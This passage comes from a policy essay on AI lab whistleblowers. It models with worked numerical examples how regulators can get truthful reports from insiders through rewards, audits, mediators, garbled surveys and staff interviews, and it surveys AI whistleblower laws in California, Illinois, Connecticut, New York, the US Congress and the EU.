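Ercole takes the amnesty idea from competition law, where authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess, giving each member a reason to confess before the others. Ercole also points out that secrets become harder to keep as more people share them. If each person independently has a 10% chance of talking, a group of four has a 66% chance of keeping its secret, and a group of twenty has a 12% chance.

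A similar reward can rule out shared silence in the running example. Suppose the law guarantees 11 to an insider who reports danger, but only if the other insider doesn't. Someone who breaks a shared silence then gets at least −12 + 11 = −1, which is better than −2, so silence is no longer an equilibrium. The reward also removes the tie that made the truthful equilibrium weak. If the colleague calls a dangerous model safe, reporting the danger gives −1 instead of −12, compared with −5 for also calling it safe. A false alarm about a safe model still leaves an insider worse off, with −1 instead of 0. All of this requires a reward between 10 and 12. If both insiders report the danger, the regulator owes no reward and loses only 1.2.

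The insiders could still agree that one of them will report and share the money. The regulator would learn the truth but pay 11 for every dangerous model, or 3.3 on average, which brings its total loss to 4.5. It would pay the same if only one insider knew of the danger. Paying would then be better than hearing nothing only if the regulator gave money less than about 61% of the weight it gives harm. Honest mistakes are also a problem. If a disagreement no longer convinces the regulator that the model is dangerous, it will restrict the model instead of halting it, and a false alarm about a safe model would then earn an insider −2 + 11 = 9.

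## What if the regulator cannot promise how it will investigate?

Most schemes for getting information from insiders rely on someone following up on their reports. An agency that has made no binding promise to investigate will do so only when it expects the findings to be worth the effort, and insiders can work out when it will.

### The audit paradox

Suppose a law requires one insider at each lab to certify whether its model is dangerous. Of 200 models, 60 are dangerous and 140 are safe. These are the same odds as in the running example, but the payoffs are different. An investigation costs the regulator 2 and always reveals whether the model is dangerous, and uncovering a hidden danger is worth 10. An insider who hides a danger gains 4 if the regulator doesn't investigate and loses 6, mostly through a fine, if it does.

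A regulator that could commit would investigate 40% of the models that insiders certify as safe. Lying would bring an expected gain of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so insiders would gain nothing on average by lying. (A slightly higher percentage would make honesty the better choice.) Every insider would be honest, and the regulator would spend 112 on 56 investigations.

None of those investigations finds anything. Once insiders have submitted their certificates, a regulator that cannot commit to investigating knows that the certificates are all true and would rather save the 112. Insiders expect this and lie, which makes investigating worthwhile again.

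Pollrich (2015), in *Mediated Audits*, points out that a contract cannot easily force anyone to audit, especially if the best policy is to audit at random. An insider at an uninvestigated lab can't tell whether the agency randomly selected other labs or never made a random selection.

### Just enough lies to make checking worthwhile

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, analysed the contract a principal should offer when it cannot commit in advance to how it will audit. The principal hires an agent whose production costs are either high or low, and only the agent knows which. An agent with low costs may claim high ones to get more pay. The principal can audit the claim at a cost and fine the agent if the claim is false. In equilibrium both sides randomise. Agents with low costs lie just often enough to make an audit worth its cost, and the principal audits just often enough to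 make lying no better than telling the truth.

In the certificate example, the regulator is willing to investigate at random only if one in five certificates of safety is false, because the expected loss from not investigating a certificate (0.2 × 10) then equals the loss of 2 from investigating it. This happens when 35 of the 60 insiders with dangerous models lie, which makes 35 of the 175 certificates of safety false. The regulator investigates 40% of the 175, or 70 models, and uncovers 14 of the hidden dangers but misses 21. Its total loss is 140 from investigations plus 210 from missed dangers, or 350, about three times its loss with commitment.

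Heavier penalties for insiders make this worse. If a caught liar lost 12 instead of 6, the regulator would need to investigate only 25% of the certificates to make lying unattractive. But the number of lies would stay at 35, because it depends only on what an investigation costs the regulator and what a discovery is worth. With fewer investigations, the regulator would miss about 26 dangers instead of 21. (In Pollrich's version of Khalil's model, a heavier fine does reduce lying, because the principal keeps the fine and so has more reason to audit.) Cheaper investigations are a better remedy here. If each cost 1 instead of 2, only about 16 insiders would lie.

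If an investigation cost more than 3, a regulator that cannot commit would never investigate. Even if all 60 insiders with dangerous models lied, only 30% of the certificates would be false, so checking one would bring in only 3 on average. A regulator that could commit would still investigate at a cost of 3.5, because 56 investigations would cost 196 and prevent lies that would cost 600.

Khalil finds that the lack of commitment also distorts the contract. The principal asks an agent with high costs to produce more than would be efficient if everyone knew the costs, and audits more often than it would if it could commit. Principals in such models usually accept some inefficiency so that agents profit less from their private information. In Khalil's model, agents make no such profit, and the principal accepts inefficiency to limit lying. By analogy, an agency might choose safety rules it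 would not otherwise want because they make its inspections worthwhile. The overproduction seems to depend on the details of the model, because output is efficient in Pollrich's version, where the fine is a fixed sum.

### A mediator who chooses the cases

In Khalil's equilibrium, many liars go uncaught because the principal audits without knowing who lied. Pollrich shows that a mediator can prevent this. The agent reports privately to the mediator, who picks the contract and advises the principal whether to audit.

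In the certificate example, all the insiders could tell a mediator the truth. The mediator immediately names 46 of the 60 dangerous models to the regulator. It puts the other 14 on a list with 56 safe models, chosen at random, and recommends investigating the whole list. One in five models on the list is dangerous, so the regulator is willing to follow the recommendation. The regulator has no reason to investigate the remaining 84 models, which are certainly safe.

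An insider who calls a dangerous model safe has a 40% chance of being put on the list and caught lying, so the insider gains nothing by lying. Insiders who tell the mediator the truth pay no fine, whatever the investigation finds.

| | Investigations | Dangers missed | Regulator's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commitment | 56 | 0 | 112 |
| Without commitment | 70 | 21 | 350 |
| Without commitment, but with a mediator | 70 | 0 | 140 |

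Pollrich's own mechanism is harsher because the principal audits only to collect fines, so some agents who were honest with the mediator must be fined too. The contract compensates them with higher pay. Pollrich proves that some arrangement with a mediator always beats a contract that relies on random audits. He suggests the principal could hire consultants to negotiate with the agent and then recommend whether to audit.

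The consultants would have to keep the agent's answers secret until after the audit. If the regulator could read them, it would audit the 14 dangerous models and skip the 56 safe ones, and the agent would again benefit from lying. The auditors must also be hard to bribe. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* that auditors can be useless if the agent can easily compromise their independence, even when the sanctions for fraud are severe.

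### When rewards attract false tips

Tips raise a different problem, because the regulator may receive too many bad ones. With the same costs and values, a tip is worth investigating only if it has at least a 20% chance of being true.

Suppose 100 insiders suspect a danger. Ten have strong grounds and are right 80% of the time, while the other 90 have weak grounds and are right 5% of the time. For any insider, the time and risk of filing a tip amount to a loss of 0.5. The regulator pays a reward only if it confirms the danger, and the money comes from the lab's fine, so the reward costs the regulator nothing.

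With a reward of 10, an insider with a weak suspicion can expect at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from reporting, which only covers the cost of filing. Suppose that only the ten insiders with strong grounds report. The regulator investigates all ten tips, finds 8 dangers and gains 80 − 20 = 60.

With a larger reward, everyone would want to file. But if they all did, only 12.5% of the tips would be true, so the regulator would ignore them all, and then nobody would file. In equilibrium, 40 of the insiders with weak grounds file, so that exactly one in five tips is true. The regulator investigates just enough tips to keep those insiders indifferent between filing and not filing.

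| Reward | Tips | Share investigated | Dangers found | Regulator's net gain | Expected reward for an insider with strong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| 20 | 50 | 50% | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 40 | 50 | 25% | 2.5 | 0 | 8 |

Raising the reward above 10 eliminates the regulator's gain. It also doesn't help well-informed insiders, because the chance of an investigation falls as fast as the reward rises. An agency therefore can't win over employees with a lot of equity just by offering a larger reward.

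The regulator could charge people for tips that prove unfounded. With a charge of 1, it could offer a reward of up to 29 without making weak suspicions worth reporting, and an insider with strong grounds could expect about 23. But the regulator cannot collect a charge from an anonymous source, and a conscientious engineer who is 80% sure might stay silent rather than risk having to pay.

Sifting tips before investigating them is more promising. Suppose a quick reading costs 0.1 per tip and weeds out three-quarters of the weak ones without losing any strong ones. If the regulator always sifts, the reward can rise to 40 before weak suspicions are worth reporting. Sifting has the same flaw as auditing, because it wastes time if nobody files weak tips. But it is worthwhile if even one tip in eleven is weak, since reading eleven tips costs 1.1 and weeding out a weak one three times in four saves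 1.125 on average. The audit paradox is therefore milder when checks cost less.

These insiders care only about money. If more than 40 of the 90 with weak grounds would file out of worry alone, fewer than one in five tips would be true even without a reward. According to Beri and Baker, the few economics papers on the best design of whistleblower programmes, including two by Yehonatan Givati, barely discuss motives. Beri and Baker cite a 2009 paper by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur which shows that the best policy depends on whistleblowers' motives.

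It is hard to say how common unfounded tips are. The SEC rewarded about one person for every 530 tips it received in fiscal year 2024. Some of the other tips may have been true, because a tip earns nothing unless it leads to a sanction, and cases can take years. The figure also doesn't show how many tips the SEC followed up. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but the sample includes only people whose tips succeeded.

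### How an investigation exposes an informant

Following up a true tip can also harm the person who sent it. If an agency investigates only when someone has reported, the employer can infer from an investigation that there was a report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who can credibly threaten to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if the authorities intervene. The more closely interventions depend on reports, the better the wrongdoer can target the threat, so authorities that respond too readily to reports end up receiving none.

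Suppose a lab has 100 teams, each with one employee who could report on it, and 10 of those employees do. The regulator investigates 60% of the teams with a report and 20% of the teams without one:

- 6 of the 10 teams whose employee reported;
- 18 of the 90 teams whose employee stayed silent.

The chance that a given investigation followed a report is 6/24, or 25%. If the regulator had investigated only the ten reported teams, that chance would have been 100%.

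This protects employees in two ways. First, a manager who tried to punish only informants would punish the wrong employee three times out of four. Second, it becomes harder for a manager to threaten to dismiss the employee after any investigation. When investigations follow only reports, the lab never has to carry out a threat that works, because everybody stays silent and the regulator doesn't investigate. With unprompted investigations, the regulator would look into 20 teams even if nobody reported, so the lab would have to dismiss 20 loyal employees or show that its threat was empty.

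The regulator can achieve this without ignoring any reports. If it followed up all ten and also investigated 30 of the 90 silent teams, the chance that an investigation was prompted by a report would still be 25%. It would find more dangers but would need to carry out 40 investigations instead of 24, so ignoring some reports lets a regulator with fewer staff protect informants.

This works only if the unprompted investigations look like the others. If inspectors go straight to the right test log at some labs and search without direction at others, managers will soon learn to tell which investigations followed a report. The 25% is also the chance that someone reported, and the employer may then try to work out who it was. If four people knew about the problem and all seem equally likely to have spoken, each has about a 6% chance of being the informant.

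### Why a regulator would drop the unprompted investigations

Suppose all ten reports are true and the silent teams are hiding no dangers. An investigation still costs 2 and a confirmed danger is still worth 10. Under the original policy, the six investigations that follow reports net 48 and the 18 unprompted ones cost 36, which leaves a gain of 12.

That is better than hearing nothing, but the regulator can do better still once the reports are in. Dropping the 18 unprompted investigations saves 36 and following up the four ignored reports adds 32, which raises its gain from 12 to 80. Next year's employees notice that every investigation followed a report, so they don't report.

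This is another form of the audit paradox. If people feel safe enough to report, a silent team is probably fine, so investigating it is a waste. A regulator without commitment would investigate silent teams only if at least one in five of them hid a danger. For the share to be that high, fear would already have to be keeping many people from reporting.

Agencies may also find it hard to defend such a policy in public. An official would have to explain why the agency spent money on 18 teams nobody had complained about while it ignored four true warnings. If an accident followed one of those warnings, few politicians would accept protecting other informants as a reason for having ignored it.

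### A survey that adds its own complaints

Noise in the reports can also protect people, and a large field experiment has tested this. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company has more than 25,000 employees, and its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. The researchers asked workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually.

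The survey recorded some workers' answers as given. For other workers, it recorded two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, a method the researchers call *hard garbling*. If a supervisor saw a recorded complaint, the worker could plausibly say that the survey had produced it. The researchers also tested whether it helped for interviewers to chat about family and hobbies first, or to stop asking for the names of the worker's team and supervisor.

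| Type of harassment | Workers who reported it when asked directly | Increase in reporting from garbling | Estimated share across all garbled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

Chatting and leaving out names had only weak effects on their own, though there were signs that they made garbling work better.

Even with the automatic complaints, the researchers can estimate what share of workers really complained by subtracting 0.2 from the share of recorded complaints and dividing by 0.8. If 24.6% of the answers are recorded complaints, about 5.7% of the workers intended one. Only about 23% of the recorded complaints are then real, close to the 25% in the example of the 100 teams.

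A numerical version of the model shows why garbling can change a worker's decision. Suppose a worker gets a benefit of 1 from speaking up and 2 from the company learning about her supervisor. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her answer will leak. The harm to her from a leak is 20 if others are certain that she complained, and proportionally less if they are unsure. Without garbling, complaining gives her 1 + 2 − 10 = −7, so she stays silent. With garbling, there is a one in five chance that the survey will record a denial as a complaint. A leaked complaint is then only 23% likely to be real, so the expected harm from a leak falls from 10 to 2.3. Complaining now gives her about 0.7, and denying the harassment gives her slightly less than zero because her denial may be recorded as a complaint, so she is better off complaining.

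Nobody could check whether the extra complaints were true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers do not make false ones, which seems reasonable given the stigma. Other evidence suggests that direct questions miss a lot of harassment. In an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

The survey itself must add the noise. An older method, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, asks respondents to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers. Respondents who fear the consequences often say "no" even when it does. As fewer "yes" answers come from the die, each "yes" becomes more incriminating, until the protection disappears. The insiders in the running example likewise would not raise false alarms to help a regulator.

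The results also cast doubt on information escrows. Only 17% of teams with at least one victim of threats had a second. The share was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow that waited for a matching complaint would have held back most of these complaints.

### What garbled reports could do for an AI regulator

Garbling can also solve the problem of unprompted investigations if somebody outside the regulator runs the survey. Suppose the 100 employees answer a survey, 10 report a danger, and the survey turns 30 of the other 90 answers into reports. The regulator sees 40 reports and can't tell which are real. One in four is real, so each investigation brings in 2.5 on average and costs 2. The regulator therefore investigates all 40 teams without having to promise it will. It gains 20, as much as it would by committing to follow up every real report and investigate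 a third of the silent teams.

Such a regulator will tolerate only a limited amount of noise. The survey could add 40 false reports, which would leave one in five reports true. If it added any more, the regulator would ignore every report, including the true ones.

This noise hides the informant from the lab, whereas Bester and Strausz's noisy channel left the regulator uncertain. Here the investigation reveals the truth, so the regulator may still halt the model. The noise can therefore reassure an employee who fears dismissal, but not one who fears losing their equity if the model is halted.

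This method also works only for simple questions. If an engineer answered "no" to a survey question about whether anyone skipped a required safety test this year, a machine could change the answer to "yes". But it couldn't easily generate a convincing account of the skipped test, with dates and documents, so a detailed tip would stand out as real. The regulator would have to start with a bare "yes" and find the details itself.

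Random garbling also makes estimates imprecise in small teams. With 50 respondents, chance alone would typically shift the estimated share of complaints by about 7 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance, but this weakens the protection for people who complain. If a team of ten has exactly two automatic complaints and a leak reveals three complaints in total, the manager knows that at least one person complained.

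Employees must also trust whoever runs the survey. Boudreau and colleagues think an outside organisation can earn that trust by working with a company for a long time, but may find it hard to do so with a one-off survey. Their respondents were answering researchers, and the risk of a leak was only perceived. An AI lab employee answering an agency that can halt a model has more reason to worry. The experiment is good evidence that deniability can lead people to report what they would otherwise withhold, but the effect may be much larger or smaller at an AI lab.

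### Interviewing everyone

A simpler way to hide informants is to interview the whole staff. If inspectors spend an hour with each of the 20 people on a team, meeting them doesn't mark anyone as the informant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list staff interviews among six ways states could check that others follow rules on AI. They consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but are unsure how well they work, because accomplices may be able to lie without being caught. Inspectors might notice inconsistencies between accounts, and better lie detectors might also help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such detectors.

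Interviews have an advantage over a hotline even if nobody fears retaliation, because inspectors can directly question people who dislike lying but might never have called. Inspectors can also ask the person who ran a test for the results, and draw conclusions from a refusal.

These interviews offer only limited protection. If the regulator restricts a model soon after them, the lab will suspect that someone talked. With 20 equally likely suspects, each has a 5% chance of being the source, but if only four of them knew about the problem, the chance is 25% each. Interviewing the other 16 does little to protect those four. Interview answers also stay in the agency's files and might leak, whereas an employee could deny a garbled answer. The agency could combine the two methods by ending every interview with a yes-or-no question, answered on a device that garbles the response.

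If the third person the agency interviews explains the danger and produces the test log, the agency will be tempted to cancel the other 17 interviews to save staff time. But the lab could then guess that one of the first three talked, and would probably suspect the third. To protect the informant, the agency has to finish the interviews and wait before acting on what it heard.

The promise to interview everyone on a team is at least easy to monitor. Everyone on a team of 20 can see whether the inspectors have interviewed them all, and they will know before the next round if the agency skipped people. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether it investigates 20% of silent teams at random. An agency that employees do not yet trust therefore has good reason to start with interviews and leave random investigations until later.

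## Which promises can regulators make to AI lab employees today?

As of December 2026, the law restricts how AI labs may treat their employees but commits regulators to very little. California, Connecticut and Illinois have anti-retaliation laws written specifically for AI labs. New York and the European Union rely mainly on general whistleblower laws, and a US federal bill is pending. None of these pays for reports or limits how a regulator may respond to one. They differ mainly in whom they protect and how.

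| Law | Status | Can an employee sue over retaliation? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Must the regulator follow up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | The attorney general enforces it | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | In force from January 2027 | Not under this act | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
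| Illinois, general Whistleblower Act | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, general Labor Law | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Yes, under national laws | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose | National authorities must |

### What California protects

SB 53 applies to developers that train the largest models, those that take more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting, or use a contract to prevent a report. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered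 employee with the authority to look into the problem. He or she needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has broken SB 53's other rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An employee can therefore report a danger that breaks no rule, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted, but only if the danger is this severe.

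The second ground also covers breaches of a developer's own safety framework, because a developer with revenue above $500 million has to publish one and follow it. If the framework requires a test and a team skips it, a covered employee can report that without having to estimate how many people could die. Colleagues who don't work on risk can report the same violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The law therefore gives much stronger protection to someone who knows of a skipped procedure than to someone who has only their own judgement that a risk is serious.

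An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favour the employee. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the lab would have dismissed an engineer for poor work, the lab would meet a more-likely-than-not standard but probably not this one. The court can also award legal fees and grant temporary relief during the case. When deciding whether to grant that relief, it must consider whether denying it would make other employees afraid to speak.

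SB 53's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies to large developers that fail to publish documents or report incidents, make misleading statements about risk, or ignore their own frameworks. It does not cover retaliation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private individuals can enforce only the law's whistleblower provisions.

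SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and the developer. An employee on a government project may therefore have less protection because of a contract they have never seen.

### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

The governor of Illinois signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its whistleblower section is nearly a copy of California's, but it is much harder to enforce because nobody can bring a private lawsuit under the act and its penalties don't cover retaliation. Those penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to much the same failures as in California, plus missing an independent audit.

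Illinois employees get better protection from the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new act amends to mention AI. The Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, applies whatever the employee's job, and lets employees sue. An engineer in Chicago who doesn't work on risk may therefore be safer reporting a danger that breaks no law than a similar engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

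Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026. It deals only with whistleblowers, whom it protects largely as California does, and does not require developers to publish anything, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that it covers anyone who already counts as a whistleblower under Connecticut law, as well as employees who work on catastrophic risks. The attorney general can enforce it, and Faegre Drinker puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation, which is very little for a company that pays AI-lab salaries.

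New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News reported that the bill proposed in 2025 included protections for employees, but the duties Mondaq lists for the act as it takes effect are disclosing safety measures and reporting incidents. Employees in New York will probably rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to the public. They can sue to recover their jobs and lost pay. But they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body, which gives the lab a good idea of who reported it. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent.

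New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has also invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a secure, confidential portal. Workers can report dangers even if no law has been broken, but the powers that Mondaq lists for her office mostly concern violations of laws such as a state data security law, the federal anti-hacking law, or the RAISE Act. She could therefore be unable to bring a case based on a researcher's forecast of disaster.

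### The federal bill and the European directive

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay.

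In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

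A federal law could also remove protections. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It contains whistleblower protections, but for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An employee who reports under SB 53 therefore can't be sure that SB 53 will still apply if the lab retaliates months later.

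The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Breaches of the AI Act were due to come under the directive on 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove that it did so for another reason.

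The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches, which include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. An insider therefore has a reasonable chance of protection even if no rule mentions the danger. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

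### What a regulator may do with the report

The insider in the running example stays silent because the regulator would halt the model. Laws against retaliation don't affect the insider's decision because they deal with dismissal, which the example leaves out.

Under SB 53, California can only fine a developer, not halt its model. This may look reassuring, because the insider in the running example tells the truth to a regulator that can restrict a model but cannot halt it. But the attorney general can pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government without asking the employee.

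The federal government can stop public access to a model at short notice. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit them. Whatever prompted the controls, an employee who reports to California's government has no assurance that the report won't lead to similar federal action. California's attorney general can also use other laws, as Bonta did when he asked a court to make OpenAI change its practices.

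A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, apparently the one Wiblin criticises, comes closest to limiting the regulator's response. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

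If Congress passed this, an employee could report a moderate danger knowing that the government had no power to halt the model over it. The limit would not reassure an employee who knew of a catastrophic danger, since the government could still seek a halt. It would also prevent the government from halting a model over dangers just below the threshold, whether or not anyone had reported them. That is a lot of power to give up if the aim is only to reassure informants, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to halt.

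### Payment

None of the state laws gives the informant a share of a penalty. Illinois sends the money to a fund run by its attorney general. The federal bill offers no rewards either.

An AI lab employee could still earn an award by reporting fraud. On 1 October 2026 the US Justice Department issued a directive to set up whistleblower incentive programmes in its new National Fraud Enforcement Division, according to the Townhall opinion column *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026). The False Claims Act already pays people who expose fraud against the government. The Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. Lying about safety tests to win a government contract might also count. An employee whose lab openly admits that its model is dangerous cannot earn an award this way, because there is no fraud to report.

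### Investigation

California's SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to read, investigate or answer an employee's report. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

The law requires more of the labs. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel, send employees who file reports monthly updates on its investigation, and show the reports to its directors every quarter. A second Mondaq article explains that developers in Connecticut must also investigate reports of catastrophic risk and act immediately to remove the danger. However, an employee with evidence against senior managers may not trust the lab to investigate it.

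Europe comes closest to promising an investigation. Under the directive, national authorities must follow up reports diligently and tell the employee what action they have taken within three months, or six in justified cases. If an authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the employee can go to the press and keep legal protection. The risk of publicity gives authorities a reason to keep their promise. However, these deadlines bind national authorities, while the AI Office oversees the most capable models. An employee who uses the office's reporting tool may be relying on the office's own procedures.

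It is too early to tell whether many employees use any of these channels. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on reports from covered employees. The figures need only cover reports that the office has reviewed, so they may not show how many it left unread. This omission is odd because prospective informants would most like to know what share of reports the office reads. Illinois requires a yearly report on safety incidents from 2029, but it doesn't require figures on employees' reports.

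### Secrecy

In California, the public can't use the state's public records law to obtain an employee's report. Before passing a report to another agency, officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the employee's identity, although the yearly figures must not compromise it. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during their initial review of the call.

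Illinois's act exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. A court would probably treat the reference as a drafting mistake, and other exemptions might apply, but a nervous employee shouldn't have to depend on a judge to correct it.

The European directive is stricter. Officials may not reveal an informant's identity without explicit consent, unless a law requires it for an investigation or court case. Even this narrow exception matters when, for example, only four people knew about a test result.

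If a California official leaks an employee's name and the lab retaliates, SB 53 lets the employee sue the lab. It provides no comparable claim against the agency for breaking its promise of confidentiality.

### Is the protection too narrow?

Critics of SB 53 object first to its definition of a covered employee. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that it leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and any employee whose work doesn't directly concern critical safety incidents. A California Legislature analysis of another version of the bill refers simply to an "employee", and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have included contractors and even unpaid advisers who work on critical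 risks.

Luskin also considers the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion arbitrary and hard to prove. She finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether an employee who wins a case can get back pay or damages. SB 53 also lets companies send disputes to private arbitration, which the federal bill would forbid.

Some of this is overstated. An employee may report a concern before any incident has caused death or damage. Luskin suggests otherwise, but the law uses those incidents to define whose job is covered, not what the person may report. The employee also needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a risk of 50 deaths, not proof that they will happen.

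Even so, SB 53 would not cover several of the people who have recently spoken up. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, not on risk, and made his forecast in public and in general terms, so the law would probably not have helped him if Anthropic had dismissed him for it. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say they lost their jobs for talking to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes this, but the law doesn't protect those conversations in any case, because organisations such as METR are neither government bodies nor managers.

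Sayidali and colleagues describe a third case, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated and cites sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. California's rules of proof are designed for disputes like this one, where the employer gives another reason for the dismissal. But harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so those rules would help her only if she had reported a violation.

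Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's test of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. In their example, it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. They argue that the test is moderate, since federal employees have had similar protection for decades and courts haven't required a catastrophe. They name New York as the only state whose law generally protects more than reports of legal violations, but the Illinois Whistleblower Act does so too.

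Lawmakers also have good reasons to draft narrowly. A report on a model may describe how to steal it or how to build a weapon with it. The California legislature said it kept reports secret for this reason, since publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A departing employee could also take trade secrets to a competitor and claim the disclosure was a warning.

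Broad protection could also encourage weak claims. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could first send the attorney general a vague warning. The lab would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If the protection covered any employee who reported any danger, a lab might hesitate to dismiss anyone.

The concern about secrets justifies limiting who may receive a report, as SB 53 already does, but it doesn't justify excluding a contractor or a pretraining researcher who wants to tell the attorney general what a covered employee may tell him. The concern about weak claims is more serious, but requiring a high death toll is a clumsy remedy. An engineer who wants leverage can easily imagine a catastrophe, while an honest colleague who expects twenty deaths gets no protection unless the lab has also broken a rule. Requiring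 a specific danger and reasonable grounds for believing in it would screen out more of the weak claims. None of these laws offers a reward for reports, so they don't attract the speculative tips that a large one might.

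## How can a regulator acquire commitment?

The AI laws now in force bind labs far more than they bind regulators. A regulator that wants insiders to believe its promises therefore has to rely on something else to make them credible, such as a court, another agency or its own reputation. Each of these works better for some of the four promises (on action, payment, investigation and secrecy) than for others.

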